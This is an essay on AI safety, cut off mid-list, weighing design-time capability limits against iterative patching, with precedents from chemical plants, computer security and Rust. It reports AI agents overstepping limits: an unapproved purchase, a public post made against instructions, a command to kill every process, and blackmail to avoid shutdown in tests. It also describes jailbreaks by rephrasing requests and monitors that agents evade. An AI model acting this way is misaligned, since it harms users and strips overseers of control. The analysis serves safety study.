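# Limiting What AI Systems Can Do by Design, Compared with Fixing Their Failures One by One

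## What it means to limit an AI system by design

There are two broad ways to keep an AI system from doing harm. Limiting it by design means building it so that it lacks some dangerous ability, rather than merely declines to use it. Patching means finding a particular failure in a finished system, correcting it by retraining, filtering or adding a rule, and then repeating this for the next one. The choice matters most for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. These systems learn from very large collections of text and images and can then take on many kinds of task.

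Suppose someone asks a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text, how to make a pathogen spread more easily. One developer trained its model on everything it could gather, including virology, and then trained it to refuse such questions. Another developer left the relevant papers out of the training data, so its model never learned the material and rephrasing the question doesn't help. Neither model gives a useful answer at first, and the two may look alike from the outside. But the first model still holds the knowledge, and a user can get at it by finding a wording that the refusal training did not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The first developer can train its model to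 refuse each new wording, but only after learning of it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models ignorant of dual-use biology (biology that serves both medicine and weapons) by training them from scratch on data without text about it. They quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and more fine-tuning can bring the hidden ability back.

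### Capability, propensity and affordances

Whether a system causes a given harm depends on its capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are easy to confuse. Its capabilities are what it can do if it, or someone using it, tries. Its propensities are what it tends to do in practice. Its affordances are the actions open to it, such as sending messages, running code or reaching the internet. Refusal training changes a model's propensity to answer questions about pathogens. Filtering the training data changes its capability to answer them. Removing a model's search tool changes its affordances.

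The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models distinguishes between capabilities, propensities and affordances. Its safety rules, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, list skill at hacking as a capability, a tendency to "hallucinate" as a propensity, and access to tools or critical infrastructure as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead counts running code and searching the internet as capabilities and uses "affordances" for a system's components and design.

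*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a program that only predicts text. A definition that refers to what the user tries to do, rather than the system, avoids most of this difficulty.

Capability and propensity also call for different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success at a task is

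P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only inside the range. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second offer is worth the most on average, $15, and a system can miss it by being too reckless or too timid. In their experiments, measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

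Refusal was not among the four tendencies they measured, but it seems to follow the same pattern, since a model that refuses too little provides dangerous material and one that refuses too much turns away the medical student. A developer who patches failures is trying to move a tendency into a band. A developer who limits capability works on the first curve instead, trying to keep θ so far below b that the system fails at the dangerous task however hard anyone tries to make it succeed.

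Affordances matter most for agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes a case where a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it made the purchase without asking. Training Operator further to ask first would patch its propensity. Without any means of payment, Operator could not have bought anything, whatever its tendencies, but it would also have been useless to people who wanted it to shop.

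A limit on one of the three can fail if another is left unrestricted. Limiting what a model knows, for example, may achieve little without some limit on what it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that access to a database can supply what training left out, with no change to the model. It adds that operators may widen a system's role over time, so limits on access need continuing enforcement.

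It takes work to tell whether a model is unable to do something or only declines to. Under the version of the Code hosted by the Future of Life Institute, testers should draw out the full range of what a model can do, using methods such as fine-tuning and careful prompting, and should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under these conditions, a model that had only been declining a task should start to do it, while one that lacks the ability should keep failing until someone teaches it the missing material.

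However, the two routes match the three terms only loosely. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has, is a patch meant to reduce capability. If Jain and colleagues are right about wrappers, it may often change only propensity.

### What a designer can limit

Designers can limit at least five things about a system, singly or together:

- What it can reach. A coding agent on a machine with no network connection cannot send the files it works on to anyone.
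- Whether it pursues goals. A weather model returns tomorrow's forecast and takes no steps to make the forecast come true.
- How many domains it covers. A chess engine can beat every human player and cannot write an e-mail.
- What it knows. A language model can lack the virology that its developer left out of its training data.
- How well it performs. A scheduling program can stop at the first timetable that suits everyone, without searching for the best one possible.

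Cutting a system's reach changes its affordances, and cutting its breadth, knowledge or performance changes its capabilities. Goals are harder to classify. The Code of Practice lists long-horizon planning and autonomous operation as capabilities, but harmful "goal-pursuing" as a propensity. A forecasting program whose code contains no step for choosing actions clearly lacks goals. It is much less clear whether a large language model trained to stay passive lacks them or only has dormant ones.

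Breadth is also a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, though most people would call it narrow. For judging a danger, the label matters less than whether the system can do the dangerous task, and a narrow tool for molecular biology could still be capable of one.

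### Where limits and patches enter

The *International AI Safety Report* divides the development of a current AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" that holds a broad range of information. Post-training refines the base model, partly through worked examples and partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. At the integration stage, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters, web access, and "scaffolding" (code that lets a model plan and use tools). GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built from several models and other parts. Developers then deploy the system to users, and afterwards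 they monitor and update it.

Developers limit what a system knows when they choose its training data. They limit its breadth, performance and pursuit of goals mainly through what they train the model to do and how large they make it, in pre-training and to some extent in post-training. The choice of which tools to connect, made at integration, limits the system's reach. Patches come later. Refusal training happens in post-training, filters on questions and answers are added at integration, and newly found failures are corrected in updates after release.

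Because of this order, a developer who notices after pre-training that the data contained something dangerous must either repeat the most expensive stage or patch the model. The same report estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a strong incentive to patch. To limit what a system knows, someone therefore has to foresee the danger before pre-training. Limiting its reach takes less foresight, because an operator can disconnect a tool at any time, though they can reconnect it just as easily.

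The word "design" also slightly overstates how much control developers have in the early stages. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers build to a precise specification and can work through the hazards in advance. Developers of a large model choose the data and the training objective, then discover what the model can do, rather than specifying each ability. They can remove the ingredients of an ability, but they have no list of abilities to delete it from.

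Some safeguards could count as either limits by design or patches. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, points out that the boundary between designing a system and controlling it afterwards depends on what one counts as part of the system. Its example is an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Such a filter is closer to a patch, because it leaves the model's knowledge intact and may need a new rule for each way around it.

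### Degrees of "by construction"

Engineers in other fields have long built safeguards that work even when the machine they protect does not. The control rods of a nuclear reactor drop under gravity when active control fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever raised the pressure. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, take these as their models for AI and rank safety guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone has actually tested. A distributional guarantee covers inputs that follow some stated pattern. A universal guarantee covers every action that the AI could issue. If S stands for the set of adversarial scenarios about which a guarantee makes a claim, then

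S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

The universal level requires formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a system, described mathematically, meets a stated requirement. Moon and Varshney prove such a result for the software that stands between a model and the outside world, without assuming anything about the model. The proof covers only effects that pass through the verified software, so it does not cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware. It also does not establish whether the model's statements are true.

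*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a more ambitious family of approaches, in which a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that an AI system satisfies a safety specification. The guarantee depends on a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. If that description is wrong, the system could be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

An ordinary sandbox, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of a computer, gives weaker assurance because people audit sandboxes but do not usually prove them correct. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that lay latent for nearly a decade and could give a program powers it was not meant to have.

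Filtering the training data gives an even weaker guarantee. The filter may miss documents, and a capable model might infer some of the removed material from what remains. Moon and Varshney do not rank data filtering, but they hold that no method acting on the AI itself reaches the universal level, because all such methods depend on learned behaviour nobody can verify. That reason seems to apply to filtering too. So the evidence that a filtered model is safe is the same kind as for a model that refuses, namely that people tested it and it did not give dangerous answers. Filtering still counts as a limit by design because it takes more work to undo, since an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just find a way past a refusal.

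### The question to settle

For a given danger, which route leaves less expected harm for the usefulness it gives up? Expected harm is the probability of each way in which the danger could come about, multiplied by its severity and added up:

H = Σ pᵢ · sᵢ.

The EU's AI Act defines risk in the same two terms, the probability and the severity of harm. A safeguard's safety cost, C, is what it gives up in usefulness, speed or money. A system that is switched off has an H of zero, so comparing H alone would not show which route is better. A fair comparison measures either each route's H at the same C or the C each route needs to reach a tolerable H.

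The risks that are hard to estimate differ between the two approaches. An estimate for patching has to include failure modes (distinct ways of going wrong) that nobody has found yet. An estimate for a limit by design has to include the chance that the limit fails to block everything it should or that someone removes it, along with every harm it was never meant to stop. The approaches also differ in how much legitimate use they prevent. A filter that removes virology takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, whereas a well-aimed refusal blocks only particular answers. The Code of Practice favours methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and notes that such precision takes more technical effort.

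How far design can limit an AI system may well depend on the danger. An operator can prevent unwanted purchases by withholding access to a means of payment. Help with a pathogen depends partly on specialised knowledge, which a developer can try to leave out. Skill at manipulating people seems to draw on the same command of language that makes a chatbot useful, so it is hard to see what a designer could remove.

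## The case for limits by design

The case for limits by design is an argument about failures that nobody has found yet. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which a general system could fail.
2. A patch removes one instance of a failure, while a limit removes a whole class.
3. Some failures are irreversible, so a developer cannot wait for the first one and then correct it.
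4. A capable system, or a person attacking one, will look for whatever the patches missed.

If all four conditions hold for a danger, patching will leave gaps, something will find them, and the correction will come too late. A limit would then leave less expected harm than patching, if it works and its drawbacks aren't too great. Most of the evidence comes from chemical engineering and computer security, where people have tried both approaches for decades.

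### Listing the failures in advance

Safety engineers usually start from a list of things that could go wrong. In fault tree analysis, they start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and identify the faults that could combine to cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start with the known ways each part can fail and trace the effects on the whole system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, stress that such analysis depends on knowing where the system will operate. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the main protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Even an electric car motor is hard to analyse without knowing whether the car will have one at each wheel or one on the rear axle. A general-purpose model has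 far more possible uses than a motor.

Testing cannot rule out every failure, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, an article in a US Air Force journal, remarked that the Sun would burn out before anyone had tried every possible program on a substantial computer. Language models are no easier to test exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words. Most of these are nonsense, but even the small fraction that makes sense is too large to test. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws the same comparison with software testing and concludes that repeated rounds of red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and retraining still give no dependable guarantee.

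*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of accidents such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that people often knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act on it. Some staff at NASA and its contractors, for example, knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail. This hardly helps the case for fixing failures one by one, which depends on organisations correcting the failures they know about. It suggests that a longer list of known hazards would not have been enough to prevent these accidents.

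A more serious difficulty is that the premise also counts against limits, because if nobody can list the dangers, nobody knows what to leave out. The reply is that a designer has to identify a danger but not every way of reaching it. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making pathogens has to know that pathogens are dangerous, but does not have to foresee every way a user might ask for help. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes a similar advantage of robust design in engineering. A lift with a large margin of strength can carry unexpected loads, so its engineers do not have to work out exactly how people will use it.

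The premise therefore supports using limits to guard against known dangers that could arise in ways nobody has foreseen. Only very broad limits, such as cutting off a system's access to the outside world, seem likely to help much against dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Removing a class of failures

Chemical engineers call their version of limits by design "inherently safer design". The idea is older than the name. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of building a village on high ground instead of managing floods with dikes. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, made the idea explicit after a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England. In his lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable or toxic materials, or such high temperatures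 and pressures.

A guide to the fundamentals, AIChE (2012), lists four strategies. Designers can substitute a less hazardous material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions (by dilution or refrigeration, for example) or simplify the plant. The guide also places safeguards on a spectrum:

- Inherent safeguards eliminate the hazard or greatly reduce it.
- Passive safeguards contain it without any device having to act, as a strong enough reactor vessel does.
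- Active safeguards, such as sprinklers and control systems, have to work when the moment comes.
- Procedural safeguards are rules, training and emergency plans.

The guide describes inherent and passive safeguards as the most reliable but says a plant needs all four types. In these terms, leaving virology out of a model's training data is an inherent safeguard, and an external filter on the questions it receives is an active one. Refusal training seems closest to a procedural safeguard, because it resembles teaching an operator the rules.

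Computer security has a long record of fixing failures one by one. In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files while also serving users without clearance. "Tiger teams", on which Schell served, tested the candidates by trying to break in as ordinary users with limited access. In Schell's experience, they found serious weaknesses every time, within hours or days. On one machine they asked for the password file by name, and the computer printed it. One organisation worked hard to fix a system called GCOS, but the team easily got around the fixes. Multics had the best security design Schell had encountered, and its manufacturer corrected every flaw the team reported. The team then broke in again through a new flaw that the corrections had created.

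Schell expected this pattern to continue because new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Most holes came from oversights in difficult design problems, and anyone writing a fix faces the same difficulty. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, likewise describes this "penetrate and patch" work as unending in most cases. It adds that engineers could not repair some flaws because the system's operation depended on them.

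Schell's alternative was a "security kernel", a small set of programs (typically ten to twenty subroutines) that controls every other program's access to stored information. If the kernel correctly implements a mathematical model of the access rules, no bug or deliberately planted flaw elsewhere in the computer can give a user a forbidden file. An evaluator then has to check one small component instead of imagining a nearly endless number of attacks.

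Kernels did not end the need for testing. Landwehr and colleagues warn that programmers writing the code can reintroduce a flaw that the specification avoids. In 2013, Schell claimed that techniques from the 1980s had produced "bug-free software". Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) replied that such software was merely "too hard to patch".

The best data on limits by design come from programming languages. A program in C or C++ can read or write beyond the block of memory meant for it, and attackers can exploit such errors to get past other defences. For decades programmers mostly found and patched these errors one at a time. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects most code that could contain them. Google describes Rust as eliminating "entire classes of memory-safety vulnerabilities by design" (Google,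 2025), and now writes much of the new code for its Android phone system in memory-safe languages.

Google (2022) counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the count was below 50 by 2024. According to figures relayed by ThreatDown, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

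Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation does not mean causation. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, offers a more direct comparison. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is very rough, and people have probably had less time to search the newer code, but the gap is so wide that neither seems likely to explain much of it.

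Rust still allows some memory safety bugs, however. About 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check, and the one flaw came from there. Android's memory manager, a second safeguard, would have stopped anyone from exploiting it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find several more such bugs in the standard library that comes with Rust. Code written entirely in "safe" Rust could trigger some of them.

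Rust also does not help with other kinds of flaws. Android's November 2026 updates alone patched more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which a good limit removes nearly all flaws of the kind it targets and no others.

### When the first failure is final

In 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Several safety devices failed to contain the resulting cloud of toxic gas, which killed an estimated 4,000 to 20,000 people, according to *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects* (Hoff, 2023). The plant did not need to store the chemical, which was used only as an intermediate in making the pesticide. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* estimates that if workers had used it as they made it, a leak could have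 released at most a few kilograms, whereas the tank released about a hundred tons. Many companies learned from the disaster and cut their stocks of such chemicals within a year, but too late to prevent the deaths in Bhopal.

A failure can also be final because it disables the means of correcting it. One tiger team planted a "trap door" of fewer than ten instructions in the master copy of Multics, which let the team back in even after the manufacturer had fixed the original flaw. The manufacturer unknowingly sent the trap door to every site that used Multics, and could not find it even when told that it existed and how it worked. The team also deleted its own traces from the log of unauthorised access. Patching works only if someone notices the failure and still controls the system afterwards, and neither was true here.

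People can recover from most failures of today's AI systems. A customer can return an unwanted purchase, and a developer can learn from a thousand wrong answers without much harm. A pandemic that began with an engineered pathogen would be much harder to recover from. This argument for limits by design therefore applies only to a small set of severe dangers, and people disagree about how likely those are. Kroll and colleagues hold that designing hazards out is better than controlling them, and that AI research gives this too little attention. But they reject a focus on catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, because they think it distracts from how risks arise in real systems.

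### Who looks for the gaps

Undiscovered failures matter more because attackers search for them deliberately. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one question in a billion, ordinary users will rarely come across that question, but an attacker will keep searching until they find it. Schell called this a "rather unbalanced contest", since the designer must find every hole and the attacker needs only one. He also objected to summarising the threat in a single probability, because that can treat a planned attack as a random accident. Attackers could also practise on a similar computer of their own before approaching the real target, as they can today with any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download.

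This evidence concerns human attackers. We can learn little from old break-ins about whether an AI system would itself look for gaps, because that depends on the system's propensities. But an agent could get around a patch without hostile intent. If the patch leaves open a shorter route to the agent's goal, an agent that is good at finding routes may well take it.

Attackers will also search limits for gaps. FORGE Lab's scanner found holes in Rust's safety guarantee, and an attacker with similar tools could have found them first. Defenders can use the same tools to find and patch failures. So the premise favours limits only to the extent that they have fewer gaps to find. That was clearly true of Schell's kernel, which was far smaller than the rest of the computer. It is harder to know whether it is true of a filter that removes topics from training data.

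### A decision rule with numbers

The premises can be combined into a rule: a limit is better than patching when the additional expected harm it removes exceeds the value it gives up. The following example uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter most.

Suppose that patching leaves N unknown failure modes, all leading to the same severe harm. Each year, someone finds and uses any given one of them with probability q before the developer patches it, independently of the others. One success is enough to cause the harm, which has severity s. The expected harm under patching is then

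H(patch) = s · [1 − (1 − q)^N].

Let f be the chance that the limit fails, and suppose that a failure brings the danger back to the level patching would have left. The limit then removes (1 − f) · H(patch), so it is better when

(1 − f) · H(patch) > C,

where C is the value that the limit gives up each year beyond what patching would.

If s = 1,000, q = 1%, N = 20, f = 10% and C = 100, the chance that someone uses at least one of the 20 failure modes is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18.2%. The expected harm under patching is then 182. The limit removes 90% of that harm, or 164, and subtracting C leaves a net benefit of 64.

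The table gives the limit's net advantage for other values of N and f, with the rest unchanged. Patching is better wherever the number is negative.

| Unknown failure modes (N) | Limit never fails | Fails 10% of the time | Fails 50% of the time | Fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −51 | −56 | −75 | −90 |
| 20 | +82 | +64 | −9 | −64 |
| 50 | +295 | +255 | +97 | −21 |

Whether a limit is better than patching depends on how many unknown failure modes patching leaves, as well as on how likely the limit is to fail. A limit with a 10% chance of failing is better only if there are at least 12 unknown failure modes. With ten or fewer, the limit's drawbacks outweigh its benefits even if it never fails. With 20, the limit is better until its chance of failing reaches about 45%, and with 50, until about 75%.

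Severity matters just as much. In the original example, the limit is worth imposing only if s is above about 610. If the harm were reversible and s were only 100, patching would be much better.

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody knows N. Under this formula, uncertainty about N lowers the expected harm under patching, so it does not favour the limit. If there are equally likely to be 0 or 40 unknown failure modes, the average is still 20, but the expected harm under patching falls from 182 to 166. Better search tools have no clear effect. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of finding each failure mode but also lets the developer patch half of them first, the expected harm stays at about 183.

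The cost C may also be smaller than it looks, or even negative. At Google, changes to Rust code spend about 25% less time in review than changes to C++, and engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep concludes that the safer path is now also the faster one. Old code is also getting easier to convert. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google replaced an image-processing library with an AI-assisted Rust version that ran as fast, though the translation still needed human oversight. It would be optimistic to expect the same from limits on AI models, whose costs have to be assessed separately.

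### Systems without specifications

The precedents may not carry over to AI. Kletz could measure how much of a chemical a plant held, and a compiler can check each line of Rust against exact rules. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much virology a model knows. Lee and colleagues describe the traditional safety argument as a deduction. To show that an aircraft's controls are safe, engineers divide that claim into claims about components, then settle those with design checks, tests and proofs. With a learned model, much of the evidence comes from trying it out, often without an agreed right answer to compare its output with. The supplier may also change the model without telling the company whose product relies on it.

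One reply is that a designer has to specify only the limit, not the system it constrains. Schell's kernel protected files from programs that nobody had specified or even examined. This reply works well for limits on what an AI system can reach, because a designer can write down exactly which actions a piece of software will let through. It works less well for limits on knowledge, because a developer specifies the training data and not what the model learns from it. McDermid and colleagues discuss "inability" arguments, that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. For a model trained on filtered data, these arguments still depend largely on tests. The reply is weakest for limits on goals, because it is unclear what a specification of "has no goals" would contain.

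A second reply is that the lack of a specification is at least as bad for patching, because a tester without one cannot tell when the patching is finished. This seems right, but it only shows that both approaches are less certain for AI than the precedents suggest.

People who work on AI security do not appear to treat limiting systems by design and fixing their failures one by one as rival approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third and formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and specifications for top-tier red teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell related services.

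### Risk that moves elsewhere

Removing one hazard can increase another. According to AIChE's guide, a process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and any change made for one hazard will affect others.

Schell saw this happen with a crude limit. Because the military could not trust its computers to keep users apart, it often gave each level of secrecy its own machine, or cleared every user for everything on a shared one. The computer could no longer leak a file to someone without clearance. But more people needed clearance, which raised the chance of admitting someone untrustworthy. Staff also had to review large amounts of printout by hand, with little chance of spotting a secret that had slipped in. Something similar could happen at a company that bars its coding agent from the network, if employees start transferring files for the agent and stop checking them.

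The decision rule can accommodate this. If R is the expected harm that the limit creates elsewhere, the limit is better when

(1 − f) · H(patch) − R > C.

In the original example, the limit stays ahead as long as R is below 64, but R is hard to estimate because it also includes failures nobody has thought of.

Sometimes the property that makes a thing useful also makes it hazardous. Gasoline has to burn, so no process for making it can eliminate the danger of fire, although a plant can keep less of it on site. Kletz accepted this. He believed that good design and operation could control large stocks of hazardous materials where they were essential, and he did not want to ban plants that held them. He asked designers to make a low inventory one of their aims, because in the past they had usually given no conscious thought to the quantity.

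## The case for fixing failures as they appear

The companies that build the most capable AI systems agree with advocates of limits that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general system could fail. But they conclude that the best way to find and correct the failures is to put a system into use, on a small scale at first.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, calls this "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to that system and the next. For this to work better than limiting what a system can do by design, general ability must also be worth a lot, correcting one failure must prevent others that nobody has found yet, and several imperfect safeguards must together catch nearly all failures.

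### Learning from use

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's systems are only practice, and it makes sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning something from each one about the next. On this view, releasing a system helps safety because developers learn about threats from real use and society has time to adapt.

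The best reply to the objection that some failures are irreversible is that developers can learn from dangerous failures while the harm is still small, if those failures appear first in mild forms, in weaker systems with fewer users. This reply fails if a serious failure can occur without a milder one first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis, noting that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". OpenAI also describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

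Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the statement soon after it appeared, arguing that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If the default is to release and correct, people who suspect a danger have to produce evidence of it, and much of that evidence may only come from the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

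The case for accepting the risk depends on how useful general systems are. The same report estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and cites useful applications in healthcare, research and education. A limit that prevented much of this use would sacrifice very large benefits for the sake of safety.

Sometimes the same trait makes a model both useful and dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI tried out a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model's persistence also led it to keep trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. Removing that persistence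 would have prevented those failures, but it would probably have prevented the mathematical result too.

This approach still allows for limits. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may confine the model to a restricted environment, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI differs from supporters of limits largely in its default, which is to build the general system first and restrict it where the evidence calls for it.

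### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's account of its long-running model shows how patching works in practice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its example is "agentic misalignment", in which models acting on their own in fictional test scenarios sometimes took a harmful option to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

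The loop begins when someone finds a failure. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored it. It misbehaved in ways existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case the model published a research result on a public website after a user told it to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. That did little harm, but a leak of dangerous information would have been just as hard to undo.

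Finding failures also depends on how well developers search their records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a case from January 2026, which staff found only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

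The next step is diagnosis. OpenAI concluded that its controls checked each action separately, but the model could reach a forbidden outcome through steps that each looked acceptable. It also found that its models recalled their instructions less well over long sessions.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to teach good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, the model might have picked it up while learning other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so it had taught the model little about how to behave as an agent. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, the model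 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Developers can then retrain the model, add a safeguard around it, or both. OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions over long sessions, which changes what the model tends to do. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the work and alert the user.

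To test the changes, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. It also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did nothing only because it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

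Replays can only show whether known failures come back. Anthropic therefore checks whether a fix also improves behaviour on a "held-out" test, one that differs from anything in the training data.

Finally, the developer restores access and keeps monitoring the model. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention. It had made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt less. Patches can interrupt useful work too, since a false alarm stops it until somebody checks the alarm. A few weeks of limited use is also a short trial for a model whose failures had already surprised its developers once.

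### Stacking safeguards

A patch does not have to be perfect if other safeguards can catch what it misses. This approach is called defence in depth. OpenAI names it as one of its core principles and cites aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles as precedents. OpenAI's layers include training a model to follow safety values, training it to withstand hostile inputs, monitoring it after release and keeping systems secure. An accident should happen only if every layer fails at once.

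How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three safeguards each miss the same 10% of actions, that 10% still gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the same calculation for ten safeguards that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they fail together.

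Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. One simple way to represent this is to suppose that some shared weakness defeats every layer with probability c, and that otherwise each of n layers fails independently with probability q. The chance that everything fails is then

P = c + (1 − c) · qⁿ.

If three layers each still miss 10% overall, and the shared weakness accounts for just one percentage point of that, P is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers. Adding seven more layers of the same kind only lowers P to 1.0%, because P can never fall below c. Once a few safeguards are in place, finding one that fails under different conditions is therefore much more useful than adding another similar one.

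Dung and Mai ask how far current alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Five of the techniques bear most directly on patching:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer.
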